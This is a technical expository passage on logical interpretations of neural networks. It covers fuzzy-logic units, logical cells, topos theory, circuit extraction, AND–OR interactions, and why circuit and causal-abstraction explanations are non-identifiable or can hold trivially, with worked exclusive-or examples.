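Showing that a network uses a concept requires changing the network's activity and observing the output, and even this can mislead. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a language model in which one unit helped to separate function words such as "the" from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing that unit's contribution changed the loss by less than 0.001. Oskin then removed the corresponding direction from the output of the whole layer, and with it the contribution of every other unit that carried the distinction. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Removing a direction that marked sentence boundaries raised it 228 times as much. The model used both distinctions but spread them over many units, so removing a single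 unit had little effect.

The comparison with a random direction is important because removing almost anything does some damage. Removing the direction shows that the model depends on something along it, but not whether "function word" or "frequent word" is the better name. Function words are also the most frequent words, and Oskin describes the unit partly in terms of frequency. Causal abstraction, a stricter approach, compares interventions on the network with interventions on a proposed algorithm.

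### A language model with built-in connectives

Oskin's model is unusual because some of its units have a logical form by design. It is a transformer with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Each layer has a feed-forward part, and Oskin reserved a quarter of that part's parameters for pairs of units that compute

A · B ("A and B")
A · (1 − B) ("A and not B"),

where A and B are the outputs of sigmoids. With A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, for example, the pair outputs 0.18 and 0.72. If B stays at 0.5 whatever the text, both units output half of A, so the pair does no more than one ordinary unit. Training can therefore either use the connectives or reduce them to something simpler.

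After one pass through the training text, few of the model's logical units clearly used both A and B. The model predicted words almost as well as an ordinary one, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word) of 19.11 against 19.00. The logical units supplied 30% to 47% of the feed-forward output in every layer that Oskin lists. But the average of A · B was 0.134 in the first layer and 0.013 to 0.040 in the later ones, where B averaged about 0.5. The counts of individual units are better evidence than these averages, because a B that kept switching between 0 and 1 would also average 0.5. Of the 257 active units in the first layer, 221 made almost no distinction using B. Fewer than ten of the model's 4,608 pairs passed a strict test for using both A and B, and almost all of these were in the first layer.

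The first layer's logical units also mattered most to the model's performance. Removing them raised perplexity by about 187, whereas removing those of any single later layer raised it by 1 to 6. Removing all the logical units at once did far more damage than these separate effects suggest, so when one later layer's units were removed, the other later layers partly made up for the loss.

The amount of logic depended on the task. In the first layer of the language model, the average of A · B fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the text. Oskin also trained small networks with the same kind of unit on parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. When these networks suddenly began to solve the task, the share of units that used both A and B jumped from 0.6% to 47.5%, averaged over 15 runs. This is good evidence that the decline in the language model was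 not due to such units being unable to learn logic. Logic in these units seems to be less useful for predicting the next word than for parity.

The built-in "not" didn't help with grammatical negation either. The model was worse than the ordinary one on a grammar test, including many items about words such as "any", which often require an earlier "not". Its connectives combined features at a single position in the text, whereas rules of this kind depend on earlier positions. Oskin therefore added units for "M occurred recently":

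Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γ · Eₜ₋₁).

Here Mₜ is the degree to which some feature is present at position t, and γ sets how slowly the unit's memory fades. γ started at about 0.99, which is close to permanent memory, but training lowered it in every unit. The median half-life became about 1.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), which corresponds to a γ of about 0.63. At that value, a fully present feature decays to 0.63 after one token and to 0.40 after two. That is long enough for some useful rules. Some units make "than" more likely after a comparative such as "taller", and others make "by" more likely after a passive participle. In this version, the logical units in the deeper layers became more active during training, and the score on the grammar test recovered to the ordinary model's level after one pass. After the second pass, the ordinary model was ahead again.

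These readable units make up only a few percent of the network, and each version of the language model comes from a single training run. Oskin also could not extend the design to the whole feed-forward part. Training broke down after about 136,000 steps with 75% logical units, and after about 16,000 with 100%. The more basic limitation is that building in the connectives determines the form of the statements but not their interpretation. Every pair has the form "A and B" or "A and not B", but in most pairs the atoms A and B are themselves mixtures without a simple label.

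### Logical information cells

Belfiore and colleagues looked for logical statements in small networks whose units have no logical form. They based their first task on monkey neurons that fire when either the eye or the arm moves in a certain direction. In the model, the responses of 55 input units depend on the direction of a movement and on which of three conditions applies: the eye moves alone (E), the hand moves alone (H) or both move together (EH). The network has to identify the condition and the direction. Its hidden units have activations between −1 and 1.

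The researchers plotted the activation of each hidden unit at every angle, separately for the three conditions. Suppose a unit stays close to 1 for E and close to −1 for H, whatever the angle, but varies for EH. A positive activation then excludes H, and a negative one excludes E. Belfiore and colleagues call a unit that supports such conclusions a logical cell. One cell of this kind cannot identify the condition, but three can:

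| Cell | If positive | If negative |
|---|---|---|
| I | E or H | E or EH |
| II | E or EH | H or EH |
| III | E or H | H or EH |

When the eye moves alone (E), cells II and III must both have positive activations, because a negative activation in either would rule out E. A positive activation in cell II leaves "E or EH", and one in cell III leaves "E or H", so together they leave only E. In the same way, cells I and II identify H, and cells I and III identify EH.

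Such groups appeared only in some networks. With one hidden layer of 50 units, 35 units could identify a condition, but each only at certain angles. With a second hidden layer of 25 units, complete groups like the one in the table appeared, and these worked at every angle. Adding a third hidden layer produced units that could each separate one condition from the other two. When the researchers widened the second layer to 50 units instead of adding a third, most of this structure disappeared, although the wider network had a similar number of weights to the deeper one (5,450 versus 4,725).

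All these networks solved the task, so a network does not need logical cells to solve it. When Belfiore and colleagues coded the conditions as −1, 0 and 1 on a single output unit, with H in the middle, the network still classified them well. But one could no longer deduce H from the signs of its hidden units, even by combining them all. The researchers acknowledge that what they see in the layers does not explain how this network works.

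In the second task, the input shows a red and a green bar, and the network decides how they are related. Stating the three possible answers takes "every" and "some":

- Disjoint: no point is both red and green.
- Inclusion: every green point is red.
- Partial overlap: some green point is red, and some green point is not.

On a circle, a network with three hidden layers had 15 cells for "disjoint" in its last hidden layer, 10 for "inclusion" and none for "partial overlap". It didn't need any for partial overlap, because that is the only relation left when a "disjoint" cell and an "inclusion" cell both give a negative result. A network with only two hidden layers was about as accurate, but it used the waves mentioned earlier and had cells for partial overlap.

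In a harder version, both bars varied in length, so either could contain the other and there were four answers. Two cells in the last hidden layer were enough to distinguish them:

| Answer | Cell 1 | Cell 25 |
|---|---|---|
| green inside red | + | + |
| partial overlap | + | − |
| disjoint | − | + |
| red inside green | − | − |

Training did not prescribe this two-sign code, which uses the fewest signs possible for four answers. Yet every statement that a cell in these experiments could establish was a combination of the answers in the training labels. No cell represented "the red bar is longer", although this would have been useful, because together with "one bar contains the other" it determines which bar contains which. Defining the answers requires "every" and "some", but the logic in the last layers was propositional, with the answers as its atoms.

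The statements are also approximate. Belfiore and colleagues divided the range of activations into three equal bands and counted a cell as logical for a condition if more than 80% of its activations under that condition fell into one band. In most cases, around 95% did.

To find out whether the network used these cells, Belfiore and colleagues compared the logic with the output weights. About 5% of all groups of three cells could establish every answer. For each group, the researchers applied the output weights to the table of what its cells exclude. If the weights carry out the deduction, each condition should lead mainly to its own output. Groups that could establish more answers tended to have larger weights and do better on this test. This goes beyond decoding because the output depends on those weights, but it is a correlation across groups and doesn't show what happens when one group's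 activity changes. The researchers also stress that the results depend partly on which statements one chooses to test.

### A formal language for each layer

In a companion paper, *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, Belfiore and Bennequin (2021) try to turn these observations into a general theory using topos theory, a branch of mathematics. A topos is a collection of objects that behave much like sets, but its logic may have more than two truth values.

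For a network whose layers form a chain, the construction begins by assigning to each layer the set of its possible activity patterns, and to each connection between layers the function that the weights compute. In the resulting topos, a proposition can be true from some layer onwards. A chain of three layers has four truth values:

- true from the first layer on
- true from the second layer on
- true only in the third layer
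- true nowhere

"Not p" is true in a layer only if p is not true in that layer or any later one. If p is true only in the third layer, "not p" is true nowhere. "p or not p" is then true only in the third layer, whereas in classical logic it would be true in every layer. Belfiore and Bennequin interpret this as describing how the answer becomes more definite towards the output, which fits the increase in logical cells with depth.

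They then add a structure called a stack, which gives each layer its own symmetries and a formal language, and state conditions under which theories can pass forwards through the network and propositions can pass backwards. This is useful because a statement about one layer must be translated before it can be applied to the next.

The theory does not find the concepts, however, because the four truth values depend only on how the layers are connected. A network with random weights has the same four. The meaning has to come from the choice of languages and from experiments like those on logical cells. Jia, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning*, survey the wider programme of topos-based work, much of it by Laurent Lafforgue's team. They consider it groundbreaking but report that its practical applicability is still debated.

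### Deep networks as logical circuits

Finding logical cells requires a search that may fail. In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) instead derive a logical description from the weights of any fully connected ReLU network that answers a yes-or-no question. The description only has to match the network's final answer, and its atoms are linear inequalities about the input.

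Network A shows how the construction works. To get a yes-or-no answer, count an output of at least ½ as "yes".

1. Replace each ReLU by a choice. ReLU(z) is the maximum of μ·z when μ can be 0 or 1. A unit with a negative outgoing weight gives a minimum instead. The answer is therefore "yes" when the maximum over μ of the minimum over τ of μ(x + y) − 2τ(x + y − 1) − ½ is at least 0.
2. Replace the maximum by "or" and the minimum by "and". A maximum is at least 0 if some option is at least 0, and a minimum is at least 0 if every option is.
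3. Write out the options. For μ = 0, one of the two inequalities is −½ ≥ 0, which is false, so this branch disappears. For μ = 1, the inequalities are x + y ≥ ½ and x + y ≤ 1½.

The circuit is "x + y is at least ½, and x + y is at most 1½". It gives the same answer as network A for all real inputs. On the four rows of the truth table, it is equivalent to "at least one, but not both".

A large network has too many combinations of on and off units to check them all. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that only the combinations at the decision boundary, where the answer changes, need to be considered. In network A, h₁ is on everywhere along the boundary, so the false branch never arises. When the data are simple, this can greatly reduce the number of combinations. They trained a network with about 700,000 parameters on points in a plane, and its classifier was equivalent to six linear classifiers joined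 by "or". Networks trained on points that a straight line can separate almost always became linear classifiers, whatever their depth.

Snyder and Vishwanath then applied the method to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks only to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and examined which digits each intermediate classifier in the circuit accepted. In nearly every case, some of these classifiers picked out individual digits, even though digits such as 3 and 4 had the same label. This goes beyond what Belfiore and colleagues found, because the concepts are finer than the two classes the networks were trained to separate. The result is less surprising because each class consists of five visibly different shapes, but the construction doesn't guarantee it.

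One network classified all its training images correctly but only 78% of new ones, and the circuit helped to explain why. An intermediate classifier for the digits 5–9 also accepted 9% of the fours in the training images and 48% of the new ones. A second classifier was meant to exclude fours. It excluded every four in the training set, but the whole circuit still accepted 45% of the new ones. Snyder and Vishwanath concluded that this component had memorised its examples. They trained a replacement to separate 4 from 5–9 and put it into the circuit. The share of new fours that the circuit wrongly accepted fell from 45% to 9%, and overall accuracy rose from 78% to 83%.

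The repair supports Snyder and Vishwanath's diagnosis, because a wrong account of the faulty component would probably not have led to a better classifier. But the replacement learned from labels that single out the fours, which the original network never had, and this extra information may explain some of the improvement. The repaired classifier is also a new circuit of three classifiers. As they point out, this circuit does not resemble the structure of the network, so the "classifier for fours" need not exist in the network as a unit or a direction. They also had no efficient way to find the combinations at the boundary from the weights. In two dimensions they could search a grid of points, but they call finding the combinations for inputs with many dimensions a particularly difficult open problem.

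### AND–OR interactions

The most recent of these attempts uses only the network's outputs, not its hidden activity. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) divide a single input, such as a sentence, into n parts. They mask the parts in every combination, which gives 2ⁿ versions of the input, and record the network's output for each. They then describe all these outputs as a sum of weighted terms. An AND term is included in the sum if all of its parts are visible, and an OR term is included if at least one of them is.

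If only AND terms are allowed, a standard formula gives the weights. Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in T are visible. The weight of the AND term for a set S is

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula takes the output for S and removes everything that the smaller sets inside S already explain.

Suppose that a network with two parts, x and y, computes OR. Then v is 0 when both parts are masked and 1 in the other three cases. The weights are

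I({x}) = 1 − 0 = 1
I({y}) = 1 − 0 = 1
I({x, y}) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Written with only AND terms, OR therefore becomes "x, plus y, minus (x and y)". The third term is needed because the first two add up to 2 when x and y are both true. If OR terms are allowed, a single OR term with weight 1 is enough.

Both descriptions are exact, but the formula can describe any other function exactly too. There are 2ⁿ outputs to match and 2ⁿ possible AND terms, counting a constant for the empty set, and each term's weight is the output for its set minus the weights of all the smaller sets it contains. The match would be just as exact if the outputs came from an untrained network or a table of random numbers, so it is no evidence that a network has learned anything logical.

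A match with only a few terms could be evidence. Zhang and colleagues allow both AND and OR terms and choose the weights with the smallest total size that reproduce every output within a narrow tolerance. For exclusive-or, this method gives weight 1 to "x or y" and weight −1 to "x and y", which means "x or y, but not both". AND terms alone would require three terms, with weights of 1, 1 and −2.

The tests covered image classifiers, a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, and language models with up to about 14 billion parameters. An input with ten parts has 2,048 possible weights. On average, between 10 and 79 of them were large enough to matter, depending on the model. A sum using only the 100 largest weights for each input accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in the outputs. The method favours short descriptions but does not guarantee them, since almost any table of 1,024 random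 numbers would need around a thousand terms for an exact match.

Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation. They assume that the average output rises smoothly as more parts become visible, and from this they derive a limit on the number of important terms. The limit also depends on how far positive and negative terms cancel each other, which they measured in real networks rather than derived. The assumption excludes some functions, such as parity, whose average output alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of visible parts grows.

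Some of the terms recur across inputs, so they are less likely to be artefacts of fitting each input separately. In a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of 100 terms covered 83% of the important terms across 50 photographs. For motorbikes in the shape classifier, the figure was 69%.

However, the short descriptions depend on the researchers' choices. They selected the words and phrases in each sentence by hand, and for images they used the ten regions with the highest average activity. Unlike Hoare's invariant, which covers every pair of numbers, the description covers only masked versions of one input, so it does not support conclusions about other sentences. Zhang and colleagues say that AND–OR terms are not the only possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the network's function.

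The choice of terms matters just as much. An OR of ten parts is one term in a language with OR, but takes 1,023 terms in a language with only AND. The parity of ten parts also takes 1,023 AND terms, but only one in a language with a term for "an odd number of these parts". Anyone using AND terms alone would conclude that these functions have no simple logical structure. A short description in the AND–OR language is a real finding about how a network behaves on the masked inputs, but a long one may only mean that the language lacks a suitable term.

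## One network with many valid logical explanations

A network can have more than one valid logical explanation even when researchers fix the language in advance, say by allowing only the gates "and", "or" and "not", and agree on the tests that an explanation must pass. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea to explanations, which are identifiable if the accepted criteria single out one of them. They looked for this property in networks small enough to search very thoroughly and hardly ever found it.

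The criteria belong to mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. A full explanation consists of an algorithm and the places in the network where it runs. Some researchers find the places first and then work out the algorithm, while others start with an algorithm and search the network for it.

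### Circuits and their readings

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that includes at least one path from input to output. To test a circuit, researchers delete the rest of the network and run what remains. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network give different answers.

In network A, an output of at least ½ counts as "yes". Without h₂, the output at (1, 1) rises from 0 to 2, so that answer changes to "yes". The other three answers stay the same, so the circuit error is ¼. Every other way of cutting network A down also changes at least one answer, so the only circuit with no error is the whole network.

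This uniqueness disappears if the network has a redundant part. Suppose it has a second copy of h₂, also with an outgoing weight of −2. The output at (1, 1) is then 2 − 4 = −2, which is still "no", and deleting either copy doesn't change any answer. There are now at least three perfect circuits: one with the first copy, one with the second and one with both.

The next step is to interpret the circuit with a map that settles which activations of each unit count as 1 and which as 0. This interpretation map is consistent if two procedures always give the same result:

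- Let the network compute the unit's activation from its inputs, then read off the truth value.
- Read off the truth values of the inputs, then apply the gate.

The unit h₁ has three levels, 0, 1 and 2, which can be split into two logical values in two ways. Splitting between 0 and 1 makes h₁ an "or", and splitting between 1 and 2 makes it an "and". Under the second reading, both hidden units would be "and" and would have the value 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so no gate could output "no" for one of these inputs and "yes" for the other, as the network does. Network A therefore has only one consistent reading, apart from swapping the names 0 and 1. In larger networks, more of the unusual readings can be consistent.

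### One interchange intervention by hand

Researchers who start from an algorithm use a different test, causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. In the usual intervention, an interchange, researchers run the algorithm on a base input but give one variable the value it has on another input, the source. They then run the network on the base input, replace the activations thought to encode that variable with those from the source input, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

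Consider this algorithm for exclusive-or:

P = x or y
Q = x and y
answer = P and not Q

The hypothesis is that P is at h₁ and Q is at h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, an interchange on Q goes as follows:

1. On the base, the algorithm has P = 1 and Q = 0. On the source, Q is 1.
2. With Q = 1 in the base run, the algorithm's answer changes from 1 to 0.
3. On the base, the network has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. On the source, h₂ is 1.
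4. With h₂ = 1 in the base run, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as "no".

The two answers agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the two answers agree. Four base inputs and four source inputs give 16 interventions for each of the two variables. The answers agree after all 32 interventions, so the IIA is 100%.

The test can also reject an algorithm. The formula "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" has the variables M = "x and not y" and K = "y and not x". If M is placed at h₁, the network and the algorithm agree on only 10 of the 16 interchanges on M. For example, M is 0 at (0, 1), so moving its value from there to the base (0, 0) leaves the algorithm's answer at "no". But h₁ is 1 at (0, 1), so the network's answer becomes "yes". No other place in the hidden layer would work either, because the layer has the same values for (0, 1) and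 (1, 0), while M is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

However, an algorithm that passes may have more than one location. If we replace h₂ with two copies, each with an outgoing weight of −1, the pair has the same effect as h₂. If we then place Q at the first copy alone, all 16 interchanges on Q still agree. For example, with base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), the output becomes 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, which is also the algorithm's answer. The second copy alone and the pair together also pass, so the IIA is 100% for all three locations.

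### Counting the explanations of exclusive-or

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each until it computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then ran both kinds of search.

The first search covered every possible circuit and found 85 with no error. These had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because the search considered only gates located at single units. It didn't count swapping the names 0 and 1 as a new reading.

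In the second search, the researchers started from algorithms. They found 56 formulas for exclusive-or that would fit within the network's depth, and tested two of them by hand. They found 159 ways to place these two in the network with an IIA of 100%, not counting placements contained in larger ones. Both algorithms had perfect placements, so the test did not determine which one the network used, or where.

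Having several explanations isn't always a problem. The two readings of h₁, as "x or y" and as a count, both pass the interchange test if one adjusts the rest of the algorithm to match. They do not conflict, because the count determines whether "x or y" is true. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism have in mind cases like this, where explanations differ in purpose or level of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by keeping the purpose and level of detail fixed. All their explanations describe the same behaviour in terms of gates, and they count two explanations as incompatible if the algorithm or its location differs.

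Most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible by this standard, but the number probably exaggerates how much they differ. Two explanations count separately even if they differ only in how they interpret one unit or in which of two similar units they assign a variable to. The finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly is more important than the total number of explanations.

The researchers repeated the experiment with many networks, varying the width of the two hidden layers from two units to five. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose with width from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The researchers had thought wider networks might have fewer explanations because most of their units would be idle. The counts of circuit readings are again too low, because the search covered only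 circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. With three units in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the researchers increased the number of gates the network had to compute from one to four. It did not change significantly further with five or six gates. This is probably because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity. The result is mildly encouraging for large models, which perform many tasks, but these models also have far more units, and four logic gates are little to extrapolate from. Adding noise to the training inputs did not solve the problem either, since it reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the total number of readings.

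The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 units, then three layers of 3 units and a single output. Méloux and colleagues could not search all of it, so they searched only the end, from the first layer of three units onwards, using activations from the earlier layers as input. They found 3,209 valid circuits in this part. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The inputs are more realistic than the four rows of a truth table, but the part they searched is as small as the exclusive-or network, and the result gives little information about the wide layers.

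### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues read truth values directly from the activations of units. Trained networks often spread a variable over several units, so researchers may recode a layer first. For example, if one unit holds P + Q and another holds P − Q, neither holds P alone, but half their sum equals P. To recode a layer, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate between two runs, turn the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for the alignment map that gives the best match between the network and the logical explanation.

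The maps in this method were originally rotations or similar linear functions, so each new coordinate was a weighted sum of activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

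- The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that one could number them. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No layer merges two different inputs.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

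Network A violates the second assumption because its hidden layer merges (0, 1) and (1, 0). So the theorem does not apply to it, and IIA could reject the algorithm with M and K. But Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are usually reasonable. They prove, for instance, that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly merges no inputs, if one ignores rounding.

A small exclusive-or network can illustrate how the proof works. It has three hidden units whose activations are different for each of the four inputs. The aim is to align it with the algorithm that uses M and K.

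1. Give each of the four activation patterns new coordinates, such as (1, 1, 1) for the input (0, 0), (2, 2, 2) for (0, 1), (3, 3, 3) for (1, 0) and (4, 4, 4) for (1, 1). Every coordinate now identifies the whole input. Let the first stand for M, which is 1 when that coordinate is 3, and let the second stand for K, which is 1 when that coordinate is 2. The third is spare.
2. An interchange mixes coordinates from different inputs. Moving M from (1, 0) to the base (0, 0) produces (3, 1, 1), which no ordinary input produces.
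3. The alignment map must turn (3, 1, 1) back into activations, but nothing determines which ones. The algorithm has M = 1 and K = 0 here, so its answer is 1. One therefore chooses an unused activation pattern for which the rest of the network outputs 1.

This example has 60 such mixtures, and one can choose a pattern for each in the same way. The general proof works because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many patterns of real numbers, so each mixture can have its own pattern. In effect, the alignment map is a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a separate code for every input and some way of producing every answer.

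### What happened when Sutter and colleagues trained the maps

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not whether anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tried to find one by training reversible neural networks as alignment maps.

The first task was hierarchical equality. The input consists of two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, its IIA was much lower in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network makes the two comparisons early and that they are no longer available later. In networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached more than 80%.

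Even with the non-linear maps, IIA stayed near 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the rest in a single step. The cause was probably the map's limited capacity, since a map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted more than 99% of them.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Changing this variable should change the predicted name. With non-linear maps, the IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size.

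This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. A model with random weights can predict the right name only by luck. An IIA of 100% is therefore not evidence that the network can do what the algorithm does, unless we also know how powerful the alignment map was.

Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers gave almost perfect IIA throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training proceeded. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly tracked the model's own accuracy. It seems that training made the relevant information easier to use, which the best IIA at each stage would not show.

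### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers discussed a similar problem before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states makes the steps match. In 1988, Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet, because any ordinary physical system would implement every automaton.

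To illustrate the argument, suppose a cup of coffee cools from 80 °C to 79, 78 and then 77. Hoare's division of 17 by 5 also passes through four states, from (17, 0) to (2, 3). If we map the temperatures to the states in order, every step of the cooling matches a step of the program, so by the simple definition the coffee has divided 17 by 5.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the definition needs stricter conditions. His solution, described in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), uses automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the causal relations between these parts must match the automaton's rules. For the division routine, one part would have to hold r and another q. If someone changed the first part to 18 at the start, the later states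 would have to change as the program prescribes, and nothing in the coffee meets this condition.

Geiger and colleagues read the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds under these causal conditions. The new coordinates are separate, and changing one of them has exactly the effect it should have according to the algorithm. Chalmers's reply works against the coffee example but not against a network when any recoding of its activations is allowed. It could still work if the parts had to be the network's own units, since the theorem relies on the recoding.

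They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality. It first computes whether the first pair matches, then computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. No part of the circuit holds the result for the second pair, but one can recover it from the first pair's result and the final answer, because the second pair matches exactly when those two values agree. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", the objects in the second pair must differ. Under this recoding, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares both pairs. But to change the first comparison without changing the second, one has to replace the rule for the final answer as well as a value.

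Geiger and colleagues prefer to say that such a circuit does implement the algorithm, relative to a stated class of recodings, though many people would deny that it uses the algorithm. They treat whether the implementation provides a good explanation as a separate question, since not every implementation does. Putnam's argument tends to conflate the two questions. On Geiger and colleagues' view, most of the difficulty lies in choosing the recodings.

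### Restricting the maps

The most common restriction, which has some support, is to allow only linear alignment maps. In the Pythia experiment, only the linear maps followed the model's performance. A linear map would also exclude the recoding in the circuit just described, since "the two values agree" is not a weighted sum of the values. Geiger and colleagues add that linear maps may be special because later parts of the network can probably easily use any information that a weighted sum can recover.

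However, the restriction assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what researchers want to discover. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but common methods look mainly for linear variables. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of their results, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. In their experiments, the IIA of a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

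If more complex maps are allowed, there is no agreed way to weigh their accuracy against their complexity. Researchers who trained probes to decode concepts had the same dispute some years earlier, because a powerful probe can memorise the answers. They proposed several measures of complexity but did not settle the dispute.

Restricting the maps to linear ones also doesn't solve the first problem. Méloux and colleagues counted thousands of explanations that used only ranges of activation in the network's own units, with no elaborate recoding. Restricting the maps can ensure that not every algorithm fits every network, but it doesn't guarantee that only one will fit.

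Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for simplicity or sparsity did not narrow the explanations down to one in their experiments. They also doubt that the smallest circuit should be preferred, since that would mean dismissing a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

### Testing explanations on new cases

Another answer is to fit the alignment map on some inputs and test it on a different kind. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the task about names. The IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. The map did work on new sentences with familiar names, so it had apparently learned facts about particular names. This test detects the lookup tables on which the theorem depends.

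Geiger and colleagues make generalisation the main difference between an implementation and a good explanation. They argue that it would be hard to ask for more than causal abstraction if the aim were only to explain a fixed list of one network's inputs and outputs at one moment. But people almost always want to know what a system will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike in that both match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. We could not predict this from an explanation that covers only the shapes and faces already shown.

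There is some evidence that this works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and others, who located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped to predict the models' behaviour in cases where other methods could fail.

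They are less convincing when they play down the theorem by saying that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the necessary maps. That was true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but such networks learned the maps almost perfectly for the algorithm that compares both pairs and the one about the order of names. The failure on new names is a better reply, because it applies to a map that researchers did learn.

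Generalisation is less useful for exclusive-or, because the task has only four inputs and all the perfect circuits already give the right answer on all four. One could compare explanations on fractional inputs, as with the Łukasiewicz formulas, but an explanation in terms of true and false gates makes no definite prediction there. Further training could provide a test if different explanations implied that different weights would change, but this would require a theory of how the network learns, which causal abstraction does not include.

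### Accounting for the unused parts

The worked example with two copies of h₂ suggests a different test. When Q was at the first copy alone, the explanation left out the second copy, so someone who trusted it might delete that copy as irrelevant. The output at (1, 1) would then be 2 − 1 = 1, and the network would compute "or" instead of exclusive-or. The perfect IIA did not reveal this problem because the second copy was still running during every interchange.

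Méloux and colleagues propose a requirement that would catch this error. They say that in the original theory of causal abstraction, the algorithm must account for all states of the network, and researchers who leave out a component must justify this causally. They see IIA as inspired by the theory without fully implementing it. A related measure, faithfulness, depends on both how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour and how little the excluded parts matter.

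In the example, changing P and Q together shows that the network and the algorithm can disagree when Q is located at only one copy. With (1, 1) as the base, P taken from (0, 1) and Q from (0, 0), the algorithm has P = 1 and Q = 0, so its answer is 1. If Q is located at the first copy alone, h₁ becomes 1 and the first copy becomes 0, but the second copy is still 1. The network's output is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, which counts as "no". If Q is located at both copies, the output is 1 and the answers agree. Of the three locations for Q, only the pair passes this test.

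This test will not always leave one explanation. In the network with two full-strength copies of h₂, one can delete either copy without changing any answer, so either deletion looks justified on its own. Deleting both changes the answer at (1, 1). The best explanation is that the network has a spare copy of h₂, which describes both copies rather than the smallest circuit. For large networks, checking every combination of excluded parts is also far too much work, so researchers would have to sample them.

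This demand can also do little against unrestricted alignment maps. The proof by Sutter and colleagues already covers changes to several variables at once, and it uses the spare coordinate in each layer to hold information that the construction needs. The two kinds of failure therefore need different remedies. The lookup tables require a restriction on the maps, while explanations that mention only some of the units involved require an account of the leftover parts.

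### Accepting several explanations

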